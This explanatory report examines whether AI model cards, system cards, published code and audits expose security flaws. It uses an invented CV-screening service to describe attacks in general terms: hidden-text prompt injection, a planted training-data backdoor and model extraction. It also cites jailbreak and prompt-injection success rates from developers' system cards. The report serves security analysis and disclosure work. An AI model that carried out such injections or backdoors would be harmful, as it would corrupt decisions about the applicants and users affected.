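# Do transparency documentation and algorithmic audits reveal security vulnerabilities in AI systems?

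## Vulnerabilities, documentation, explanations and audits: the basic terms

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems account for their work by publishing documents that describe a model and its limits, releasing source code, explaining individual decisions to the people affected, and opening the system to auditors, sometimes because a law requires it. Most of these practices grew out of concern about accuracy, fairness and accountability. Computer security developed separately, with its own testing practices, and starts from the assumption that somebody is trying to make the system fail.

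Thorough documentation and audits sometimes reveal a system's security weaknesses, though people often assume they always do. Someone who reads a model's documentation is examining a different object from someone who attacks the company's servers. We need to know what kinds of weakness exist, and what documentation and audits are each for, before we can say what each is likely to find.

### What counts as a vulnerability

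A vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can use to make a system leak, misbehave or stop working. Security specialists try to protect three corresponding properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that the system does what its owner intends, on data that nobody has tampered with, and availability means that it works when people need it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, similarly define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm one of these properties.

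NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects more than a dozen official definitions, several of which also cover weaknesses that somebody triggers by accident. For AI systems, a narrower definition that requires an adversary is more useful because it separates vulnerabilities from ordinary error. If a spam filter lets through two unwanted messages in every hundred, its users can plan around that error rate. But if a spammer finds a form of words that gets every message past the filter, the filter has a vulnerability. It fails every time against that sender, even though its measured accuracy on everyday mail is unchanged. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction by leaving out failures, such as inaccuracy, that happen without an attacker.

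By similar reasoning, bias is not a security vulnerability. A hiring model that scores women below equally qualified men causes harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) note that many serious reports of bias may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. The evidence also differs, because a claim about a model's behaviour must be statistically valid, and one odd output is weak evidence. Cattell and Ghosh propose a parallel reporting process for such problems, which they call Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

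There is disagreement about which weaknesses in AI models count as vulnerabilities. The chip maker NVIDIA holds that a model's susceptibility to adversarial inputs is a statistical property, like bias or the memorisation of training data, and not a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition. It says whoever builds the application should design around it. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its owner's restrictions) from its policy on vulnerabilities and asks people to report them through a different channel. Vassilev and colleagues count both adversarial inputs and jailbreaks as attacks. This broader usage is the right one for judging whether an attacker can harm a system or its users, though the narrower rules may be sensible for deciding what belongs in a catalogue of software flaws.

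### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A claim that a system is secure means little without one, because no system is secure against every attacker. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) describes the three parts. The attacker's goal is to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The attacker's knowledge ranges from almost nothing to everything an insider could learn about the data, the features and the algorithm. The attacker's capabilities are the data and features they can alter.

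Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attackers by their capabilities. Some may control part of the training data, the model's parameters or the source code of the learning algorithm, while many can only send queries and read the replies. Security researchers study attackers with full knowledge of the system to understand the worst case, but attackers with almost no knowledge are the most realistic. Vassilev and colleagues add that someone who cannot change the training data, code or parameters may still mount a stronger attack after seeing them. Any kind of disclosure can therefore change the threat model, even if the system stays the same.

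### Where vulnerabilities sit, and the main attacks

A model on its own does very little. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare it to an engine without a car, and cite the finding that model code makes up only a small fraction of a working machine-learning system. An attacker can look for a way in through the training data, the model itself, the software around it, or the accounts and procedures of the organisation that runs it. Many of the definitions of a vulnerability that NIST collects name security procedures and internal controls alongside the technology, though these are easy to forget in a discussion of AI.

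Specialists look for vulnerabilities in different parts of AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues concentrate on attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leave attacks on the platforms that host the models to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Appel's review likewise reports that research concentrates on securing models, whereas practitioners run whole pipelines. Yet the CVE Program's AI working group believes that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, according to CVE Board minutes.

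Several families of attack recur throughout the literature:

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, as when stickers on a road sign defeat a sign classifier.
- Poisoning means interfering with training, for instance by slipping doctored examples into the data.
- A backdoor is a hidden rule that poisoning can plant: the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger, and then does what the attacker chose.
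- Model extraction means querying a model in order to work out its parameters or build a copy.
- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if the data came from, say, patients with a rare disease.
- Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows.

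Attackers often get by with crude versions of these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a real site to steal login details). Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images in these samples, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in research papers. Developers may not know about these attacks. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine-learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, while 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned.

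### An invented example: a CV-screening service

In this invented example, a company sells employers a service that screens job applications. An employer uploads the applications for a post, and software extracts the text from each file. A language model, which the company has trained further on past hiring decisions, reads that text together with the company's instructions. It gives each application an overall score and several sub-scores, and the recruiter gets a ranked list based on them. The company's administrators can read every CV and change the instructions.

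The service has five weaknesses.

| Weakness | Where it sits | Who could use it | What it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden text in a CV can steer the ranking | The model, and the software that hands it CV text and instructions together | An applicant who can submit one file | Integrity |
| (b) A file-loading library has a known flaw | The software around the model | Anyone who can submit a file and has read about the flaw | Any of the three, depending on the flaw |
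| (c) An administrator account has a weak password | Accounts and procedures | Anyone who can reach the login page | Confidentiality first, then whatever an administrator can change |
| (d) Poisoned training data has planted a backdoor | The training data, and now the model | Whoever planted it, or anyone who learns the trigger | Integrity |
| (e) The scores are detailed enough to copy the model | The model, through the output it returns | A customer who can submit many CVs | Confidentiality |

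Weakness (a) is a prompt injection, which an attacker can carry out without technical knowledge of the model. Weakness (d), a backdoor, is much harder to notice. Its trigger has to be rare in normal use to avoid suspicion, so the service can score thousands of honest CVs correctly while the backdoor is present.

Weakness (e) is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because extracting a model is often a step towards another attack. An applicant with a copy of the screening model could test hidden text on it in private until one version worked, and only then apply for the job. Vassilev and colleagues report proofs that an attacker cannot extract a model exactly, and that building even a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive in general. For most purposes, though, a copy only needs to perform about as well as the original, and researchers have stolen such copies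 from several online services.

If the service also scored women below men with the same experience, that would be a serious fault and perhaps unlawful. It would not be a sixth item in the table, because it would happen without an adversary.

### What each instrument is for

Documentation describes what a model does and where it is likely to fail, for people who did not build it. A model card is a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Sidhpurwala and colleagues date the idea to 2018 and say it aims to explain what a model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card is a longer report on a released AI system, including its safety and security tests. It addresses a complaint by Sidhpurwala and colleagues that a firm building a model into a product needs to judge the risks of the whole product and cannot do so from a model card alone.

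An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output or how it generally makes decisions. One common form, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For the invented service, it might show a rejected applicant that a gap in employment lowered their score and a language certificate raised it. An explanation is meant to help someone understand the model, whether that is the applicant, the recruiter or an engineer looking for a bug.

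An algorithmic audit is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria, such as fairness or legal compliance. A company's own staff or outsiders may carry it out. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, give the example of the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, which found bias against defendants of colour. They also distinguish auditing from transparency and explanation, which people often confuse with it. An auditor with access to logs, data and records can assess a system that is neither open to the public nor easy to explain. They list security among the things an AI audit may assess, alongside ethics, fairness and performance, but whether a particular audit tests it depends on the criteria. An auditor asked only to compare the scores of men and women has no reason to test the system's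 access controls.

A security test is an attempt to break a system to find its vulnerabilities, and it is the only one of these instruments with that as its whole purpose. Security tests include penetration testing and red teaming. In penetration testing, testers try to get into an organisation's computers as an intruder would. Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour.

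### CVEs and coordinated disclosure

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has its own number, so that suppliers, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. By the catalogue's 25th anniversary, the CVE Program had authorised more than 400 organisations in 40 countries to assign numbers. Many of them are suppliers who number the flaws in their own products.

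Publishing a flaw before a remedy exists would help attackers first, so under coordinated disclosure the finder reports it privately to the supplier. Both keep it confidential while the supplier works on a fix, then agree on a publication date. OpenAI, which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and to settle the publication timetable once a fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place. It generally does not assign numbers to problems on its own servers, where customers have nothing to install. A company can therefore find and fix a flaw in a hosted AI service without the flaw ever appearing in the CVE catalogue.

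It is unclear how well the catalogue suits AI. The working group that reports to the CVE Board has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get a CVE number. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a second series of identifiers, alongside CVEs, for safety hazards. Participants at a July 2026 conference identified gaps in how the program assigns numbers and matches them to products, but reached no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reported that large numbers of AI-generated bug reports had added to the program's workload, but that officials told security conferences in August the system would cope.

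Of the five weaknesses in the invented service, only (b) is sure to have a CVE. The weak password in (c) is one administrator's bad choice, and the CVE Program would normally count it as a vulnerability only if the product had shipped with an insecure default setting. The program's rules leave backdoors such as (d) to the judgement of the organisation that assigns the number. The prompt injection in (a) is on the company's own servers, so under a policy like OpenAI's it would usually not get a CVE. The detailed scores in (e) are a feature that customers pay for. Even the entry for (b) may not help an employer much. Products that share vulnerable code share a single number, so the entry may describe the library without mentioning the screening service. An employer who looks up the service by name could find nothing, and has to know that the service contains the library to use the entry.

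## What model documentation says about security

Readers can learn about a vulnerability from a document in three ways. They may find the name of a component and look up its known flaws in the CVE catalogue. They may find a test result or an admitted limitation that points to a weakness. Or they may notice that the developer has left out something important and suspect that nobody has dealt with it.

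Suppose the company behind the invented CV-screening service publishes a document about it. If the document lists the file-loading library and its version number, an employer can find the known flaw in a few minutes. If it reports that hidden text changed the ranking of 3 test CVs in 100, the employer learns about the prompt injection. An omission is harder to interpret. If a long account of the training data leaves out who could edit the past hiring decisions, the employer has a reason to ask about poisoning, but the company may have checked the data carefully without recording the check. Any honest description of the service will include the detailed scores that let a customer copy the model, though few readers would recognise them as a weakness. The administrator's weak password will not appear, because a company that knew about it would change it.

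### Where security fits in a model card

Appel lists the nine sections of the standard model card, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. None of the sections is about security, but a developer could include information relevant to security in each.

| Section | What the developer describes | What a reader could learn about security |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Authors, version, architecture, training method, licence, contact | Whether the model builds on one with a known flaw, and whom to tell about a new one |
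| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Whether the developer expected hostile users |
| Factors | Conditions and groups of people that affect performance | Conditions that make the model fail, which an attacker could create on purpose |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | How far an attacker must push a score to change the outcome |
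| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them | Whether the tests included any adversarial inputs |
| Training data | The same details for the training datasets | Whether outsiders could have slipped in doctored examples |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for separate groups and combinations of groups | Attack success rates, if the developer measured any |
| Ethical considerations | Risks, harms, safeguards and sensitive data | Security risks, if the developer counts them among the harms |
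| Caveats and recommendations | Any other concerns | Known weaknesses that fit nowhere else |

Appel notes that the template includes a place for security only under ethical considerations, within a general discussion of risks and harms. A developer can complete all nine sections truthfully and at length without considering attackers.

In 2021, Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets, the datasheet, which is a list of questions for whoever made the dataset. Appel finds that several already bear on security, such as who outside the organisation will get the data and how much of it is sensitive. The template also covers whether the dataset relies on links to outside material, which its owner could later change, and whether other people can add to the dataset and who checks their additions. A customer worried about data poisoning would learn more from honest answers to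 these questions than from most of a model card.

### What developers write in practice

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied the site as it stood in October 2022, so its figures are dated. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a model card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. A keyword search for each section found that 74.3% of cards had something on training, but only 17.4% had anything on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

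Liang and colleagues also sorted the sentences in the limitations sections by topic. The three main themes were disclaimers, limits of the data and limits of the model, such as a maximum input length or a bias inherited from an older model. Attacks were not a main theme, though some developers warned against malicious use in the sections on intended uses. But a warning that people might use a model to write propaganda concerns harm to others and doesn't explain how an attacker could make the model leak information or misbehave.

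As an experiment, a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. In that time, a writer can gather existing information about a model but has far too little time to test its security, so the card can include security results only if someone has already done the testing.

A later, larger count found that documentation of risks was even rarer. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and found that 15.9% had a documented evaluation and 2.2% had documented risks. In a narrower group of 7,902 open-source models, developers who reported evaluations were also more likely to write about risks. But among 789 models on a competitive public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have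 any documentation of risks and limitations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition on performance discourages developers from looking for problems.

These figures weaken any inference from an omission. If 98 in 100 developers write nothing about risks, a blank section is little evidence of whether a developer was careless or did the work without describing it. An omission becomes informative when a developer leaves out a subject it usually covers, or one that competitors with similar products all cover.

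Counting sections shows only that developers wrote something. For *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read ten model cards closely. They drew up 43 requirements from these cards, 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation templates and earlier studies, and recorded which sources covered each requirement. One requirement was to explain security measures against external threats. Sixteen of the guidelines and all three templates included it, but none of the cards did. Six cards gave some assessment of the risks of using the model, and one reported an audit.

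Ten cards is a small sample. If a quarter of all cards explained security measures, a random ten would still include none about one time in eighteen. But Puhlfürß and colleagues drew five of their cards from a group of 22 that earlier researchers had praised, and the other five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. If none of these cards explained security measures, such explanations are unlikely to be common in the cards of obscure models.

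The most recent survey seems to contradict this, but its search terms are too broad. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 288 of the cards contained at least one keyword on information security, more than for any other kind of risk. The keywords include "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity" as well as "malware" and "vulnerability". A card that praises a model's reasoning capabilities would therefore count, so the number of cards that discuss security must be lower, perhaps much lower.

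Chae and colleagues complain that developers make broad statements, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without saying what they tested or which adversarial conditions made the safeguards fail. A customer cannot check or act on such statements. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered, but the identity of the developer mattered a good deal. Cards from Meta and Google used far more of the keywords than those for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

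### From a component to a known flaw

A component's name is the most solid lead a document can provide, because anyone can check it against public records. In 2023, Kathikar, Nair and colleagues at Indiana University tried to follow such leads on a large scale. For *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*, they collected about 110,000 models from Hugging Face and searched their cards for references to repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share source code. Only 9,562 cards, or 9%, mentioned one. Ben Lazarine, a member of the team, explained in an account by the university's Kelley School of Business that Hugging Face does not itself provide the code developers used to build and train their models. The other 91% of cards therefore gave readers no way to find that code.

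The team then ran three automated scanners over 29,168 repositories and reported almost 6 million vulnerabilities. The scanners flag code patterns that can be dangerous, and the total counts every match, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. Almost 99% of the matches came from forks, which are users' copies of other people's repositories, so a single flagged line could be counted thousands of times. Most of the repositories were copies of Hugging Face's own projects, and only 18% of those in the collection mentioned a Hugging Face model. The scan therefore cannot show how many vulnerabilities are in the code behind the models whose cards the team had read.

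In Hugging Face's own repositories, the scanners raised 1,915 warnings, 734 of them about pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when somebody opens the file. Most of these were in transformers, a widely used library for running models. According to the Kelley School's account, users who copied a repository often kept flaws that had since been fixed in the original. A model card that names a library without its version can therefore leave the reader unsure whether a flaw is present.

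Software companies already use a parts list, the software bill of materials, which names every component in a program. An AI version would add the models and datasets that went into the system, so that a customer could check all of them when somebody reported a new flaw. In principle, a program could compile these lists automatically from the information that developers put on Hugging Face. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker) examined data collected on 760,460 models in July 2024 and found that the site was far from making this possible.

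Developers often build a new model by training an existing one further, and Hugging Face lets them declare this base model. In 16,477 cases they gave its name without its owner, which is ambiguous because names are not unique on the site. Stalnaker found 39 other models with the same name as the well-known roberta-base. Another 2,501 declarations of a base model matched nothing, as did 34,159 declarations of a training dataset. Developers also listed 675 models as their own base. Some of these errors are harmless typing mistakes, but if researchers discovered a backdoor in one of the forty models called roberta-base, nobody could reliably list the models that had inherited it.

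Even a perfect parts list would omit some of the other models used in developing a model. Chae and colleagues point out that many developers train their models on text written by another model, or use another model to judge their model's answers, and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Flaws could pass from one model to the other without any shared component. For the CV-screening service, a parts list would help the employer find the flawed library, and the backdoor if somebody had already found it in a listed model, but not the other three weaknesses.

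### Proposals for better security documentation

Appel would add a tenth section to the model card, with five fields:

- Risk analysis covers how likely and how dangerous an attack would be, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of people with access and what an attacker could gain. The CV-screening company would have to write down that any applicant can submit a file, and that applicants have a motive to cheat.
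- Training and evaluation data covers where the data came from and whether the developer removed doctored examples or trained the model to withstand adversarial ones. The company's answers would bear on the backdoor.
- Model security covers defences in the model itself, such as inspecting it for tampering, combining several models, or pruning, which means removing parts of the network. The developer would also record any watermark that helps to identify the model.
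- Stealing and inference attack mitigations covers limits on the number of queries, monitoring of users' behaviour, logins and secure storage. An employer could see whether anything prevents a rival from copying the model through its detailed scores.
- Security testing covers whether anyone has tried to break the model, for example through penetration testing, and what they found.

None of these fields mentions prompt injection or the software libraries around the model. The documentation would reveal the hidden text and the flawed library only if a tester had found them and the company had reported the result.

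Appel also adds four questions to the datasheet. Dataset makers would state whether the dataset's purpose makes attacks more likely, what protections they applied, whether anyone keeps a list of known successful attacks on the data, and whether security updates will follow. The question about past attacks is the most promising because such a list would alert every later user of a popular dataset to them.

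She acknowledges that attackers can read the new section too, especially when the model is public, and may use it to design better attacks. The person who fills it in may also lack the information, and could leave blanks or write something false. This second worry is realistic. Stalnaker found a Microsoft model whose card Hugging Face's staff had written because the team that released the model had not. Developers who neglect the existing template would probably neglect a longer one too.

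There is also no evidence yet that the new section improves security. Appel suggests an experiment in which an organisation requires some of its staff to use the section. Testers would then attack systems with and without the new documentation and compare their success rates. The result would show whether filling in the section makes developers more careful, which is a large part of her purpose. Finding out whether outsiders can identify vulnerabilities by reading it would require a separate trial.

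Sidhpurwala and colleagues would instead change the system card. They say most cards concentrate on the model and omit the controls around it, such as logins, software patches, stored logs and limits on use. In an assistant that looks up documents before it answers, the main risk may be who can read the document database. Their proposed Hazard-Aware System Card would describe how the whole system fits together, link to AI parts lists and record each known hazard with the safeguards against it. It would also list the CVEs and safety hazards the developer has fixed in the current version.

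Customers who still run an older version would benefit most from the list of fixes, since they could see which flaws still affect them. But the list leaves out flaws that the developer has not yet fixed or found. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also make it optional to disclose the hosting platform, the software that runs the model and the open-source components, so that companies need not reveal sensitive intellectual property. An employer would have the best chance of finding a CVE in those three places.

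The proposal deals well with neglect. A company's build software would generate the card automatically for each release, in a format other programs can read. A customer's software could then reject a new version if, say, the card had no security contact or listed a hazard without a safeguard.

Documentation can help attackers, though source code poses a greater danger. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing the design and the general hazards while keeping the details of attacks private, but their own example shows that hazards and attack details are hard to separate. Users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer fixes the problem and then publishes a new card that names "pop-culture framing" as the cause. That phrase is general, but it reveals most of the attack. Publishing it does little harm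 when the chatbot runs on the developer's servers, because every user gets the fix at once, but it would be riskier for a model that people have downloaded and may never update.

Chae and colleagues offer a template for open-weight models, the only one of the three to cover prompt injection by name. Developers would record whether the model can browse the web, run code or open files. They would also report the test set for jailbreaks, the success rate and the most effective kind of bypass, and state that anyone who trains the model further may weaken its safeguards and has to test it again.

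### Attack results in frontier system cards

Companies with the most capable models publish much longer documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is 153 pages long and OpenAI's for GPT-5 is 60, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Some of the material is about attacks. The contents list of one Anthropic system card includes a chapter on agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. The chapter has separate sections on people who misuse the agent and on prompt injection, including tests with adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods to the model's defences.

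Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), are among the most specific that any developer has published. On a benchmark of prompt injections, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan and reports that attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 worked in a browser.

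Readers can therefore see the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate, and can compare models on the same test. They cannot work out how safe the CV-screening service would be if it ran on Opus 5, because the browser result applies to Anthropic's own software with Anthropic's safeguards. Success rates depend on both the safeguards and the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts when the model was writing code, and in 2.09% with extra safeguards switched on. Across the four settings Anthropic tested, the rates differed by a factor of about ten. The CV-screening company would have to run its own tests, because it has its own instructions and its own way of extracting text from files. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but if those were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate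 could still be about 2%.

Such figures are also easy to misread. The success rate of prompt injections against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so any percentage has to be reported with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong prompt injections, while VentureBeat reports them as results for coding in particular. If specialist journalists describe the same test differently, an employer choosing between suppliers is unlikely to work out what it measured.

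OpenAI's main published claims about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, concern jailbreaks. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer exchanges. It bases this on its own tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. It also repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that Astra resisted them, and attacked the model with its latest automated tools. A separate post, *Path to Astra*, reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

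By that measure, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. This figure is not comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI measured jailbreaks by users who want help with hacking and Anthropic measured prompt injections. An employer worried about prompt injections hidden in CVs learns almost nothing from OpenAI's figure. A refusal rate also does not show how many times an attacker could rephrase each request, or whether the answers that got through were useful.

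The choice of test can greatly affect how secure a model appears. When the security company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2, its jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% in conversations of several turns. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for that model had no equivalent figures. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to be selective and present their products favourably in any self-reported documentation, and they recommend outside audits as a check. A weakness reported in a system card is good evidence, since a company has little reason to invent one, but a reported success warrants more caution.

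### Public documents and confidential files

Developers record some security information that they never publish. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between several audiences for documentation. Chae and colleagues explain that Article 53 requires companies that supply general-purpose models to provide documentation to businesses that intend to build on them. These businesses may learn things that the public does not.

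Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. To qualify for the exemption, developers must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, for which a model card is often enough. Attackers can study open models in private without time limits, yet most developers of these models owe customers less documentation than suppliers of closed models do.

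The Act separately requires a technical file for high-risk AI systems, with contents set out in Annex IV. The file is confidential and, unlike a model card, is meant for the authorities who check compliance. An employer comparing two CV-screening services would see only what each company had chosen to publish or share. If neither mentioned security, one might still have a thorough account of its tests in the file, and the employer would have to ask for the evidence directly.

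## What publishing source code and decision rules exposes

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers wrote for a system. It lets a reader check how part of the system works, whereas a document describes the system. Developers can also publish a decision rule, the weights and thresholds that turn information about a person or a post into an outcome. A trained model differs from both because its behaviour depends on numbers it learned from data. A company can publish any of the three and keep the others private.

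If the CV-screening company published its code, a reader could confirm the flaw that lets hidden text influence the ranking, and would normally find the name and version of the file-loading library. The code would not reveal the backdoor, and it would reveal the administrator's weak password only if somebody had left it in a file. Applicants could also read the code, and some would have a motive to study it closely.

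### The flaw in Twitter's reputation score

In February 2023, Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, was planning to publish the code that ranks posts on the site. Fortune (2023) wrote that this might help spammers game the system and flood it, or might let outside experts spot weaknesses that Twitter's own staff had missed.

Twitter (now X) published the code on 31 March, including a component that calculates each user's reputation, according to the company's description of the code. The next day, an Argentine developer reported on GitHub that groups of users could damage an account's reputation and leave the victim without recourse, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023). Unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports from other users all counted against an account. One person's block is a reasonable sign that a post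 was unwelcome, but an organised group could produce many such signals at once and make Twitter show the target's posts to fewer people.

The MITRE Corporation, the non-profit that maintains the CVE catalogue, gave the flaw a number within two days. The entry, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), is dated 3 April. MITRE would not tell CyberScoop who had requested the number.

On 11 April, NIST rated the flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database as causing a serious loss of availability, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity. An attacker could exploit it easily over the internet, without any action by the victim. These ratings produce a score of 7.5 out of 10, or "high". *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), the entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists this score.

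The score is less precise than it looks. NIST recorded that an attacker needs no privileges, although the attack requires a group of Twitter accounts. If NIST had counted an ordinary account as a low level of privilege, the standard formula would have given 6.5, or "medium". The scale is also better suited to server crashes than to people losing part of their audience, since the victim of this attack can still log in and post.

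According to MITRE's description, attackers had exploited the flaw in March and April 2023. Twitter released the code on March 31, so any attacks in March almost certainly began without it. CyberScoop reported that, on the day of the developer's report, another user told Musk that networks of automated accounts and activists were already suppressing accounts this way. People could have discovered the effect by trying it and watching what happened to the target.

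However, the evidence of these attacks is thin. MITRE links to the developer's report, several posts on Twitter and a blog, but not to any measurement of the damage. In February 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added an assessment to the same entry that put exploitation at "none", so the entry contains two official statements that contradict each other. If the March attacks did happen, victims and researchers learned from the publication what some attackers already knew, but so did anyone else who wanted to silence an account.

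Twitter rejected the classification. By 2 June, MITRE had marked the entry as disputed and added the company's reply that letting people block, mute and report, and letting this affect the ranking, was a "conscious design decision". The reply is accurate about each signal on its own, but it does not address the complaint about coordination. A feature can work as its designers intended and still let an adversary make the system misbehave, so the flaw is a vulnerability in the sense used here. The user who wrote to Musk had suggested counting only signals from accounts with a blue check mark. That would have made attacks more expensive, but it would also have meant ignoring everyone else's blocks. The entry lists no corrected version.

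Publishing the code also affected how the flaw was disclosed. Twitter had invited people to post suggestions for improvement publicly on GitHub and to send security concerns to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for private reports. The developer's report could reasonably have gone to either, and because it went to GitHub, the company had no time to respond before attackers could read it. But publication also gave MITRE a specific version of public code to refer to in its entry. If the code had stayed on Twitter's own servers, the flaw might never have received a CVE number.

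### What the 2023 code left out

Twitter withheld any code whose release it thought would weaken its protection against bad actors, including its work against manipulation and child sexual exploitation. It also withheld its ad recommendation code, the training data and the trained models' weights. Outsiders could therefore look for mistakes in the ranking code but could not check most of Twitter's defences against abuse.

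Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. He explains that models trained on users' past behaviour did much of the ranking, and that nobody outside Twitter could run them. For each post, these models estimated the probability that a user would like it, reply to it, react negatively to it and so on. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results and placed posts with higher totals higher in the feed.

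Narayanan considered that formula the most important thing Twitter revealed, but it was not in the code. Twitter adjusted the weights too often to store them there, so it had to publish them in a separate file, which it had already changed once by the time he wrote. Anyone using the published weights to audit or game the feed would need a new copy after each change.

Even genuine source code can reveal little about a system's effects, as Narayanan's discussion of Twitter's paid subscriptions shows. The code revealed that Twitter multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by a factor of two to four, which Twitter could have announced without publishing any code. Readers still could not tell how many more people saw a subscriber's posts, because a post's reach also depends on how users respond to it. Only Twitter could find that out, by running experiments. Similarly, a security researcher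 can learn from the code that blocks count against an account, but not how many blocks an attacker would need in practice, because that depends on the running system.

Would-be manipulators also misread the code. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a discussion of the release from the New York University research centre CSMaP, Sol Messing describes spammy accounts that claimed to have found the ranking weights but had found settings for a search tool that fetches posts before ranking begins. People who wanted to game Twitter could not simply read instructions off the code, but this gives little protection against a determined attacker, who would test a theory before relying on it.

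### X's later releases

A later description of the 2023 code also covers the system that recommends notifications. In January 2026, X published new code for a feed that works differently, and it expanded that release twice in the following months.

| Release | What X published | What X withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, with the weights in a separate file | Anti-manipulation code, advertising code, training data, trained models |
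| January 2026 | Code for ranking with a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI | Weights, training data, the trained model |
| May 2026 | A small trained model, software to run it, and code for placing advertisements and classifying content | The full-size ranking model |
| August 2026 | Weights, filters and a tool for checking labels on accounts and posts | The Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules |

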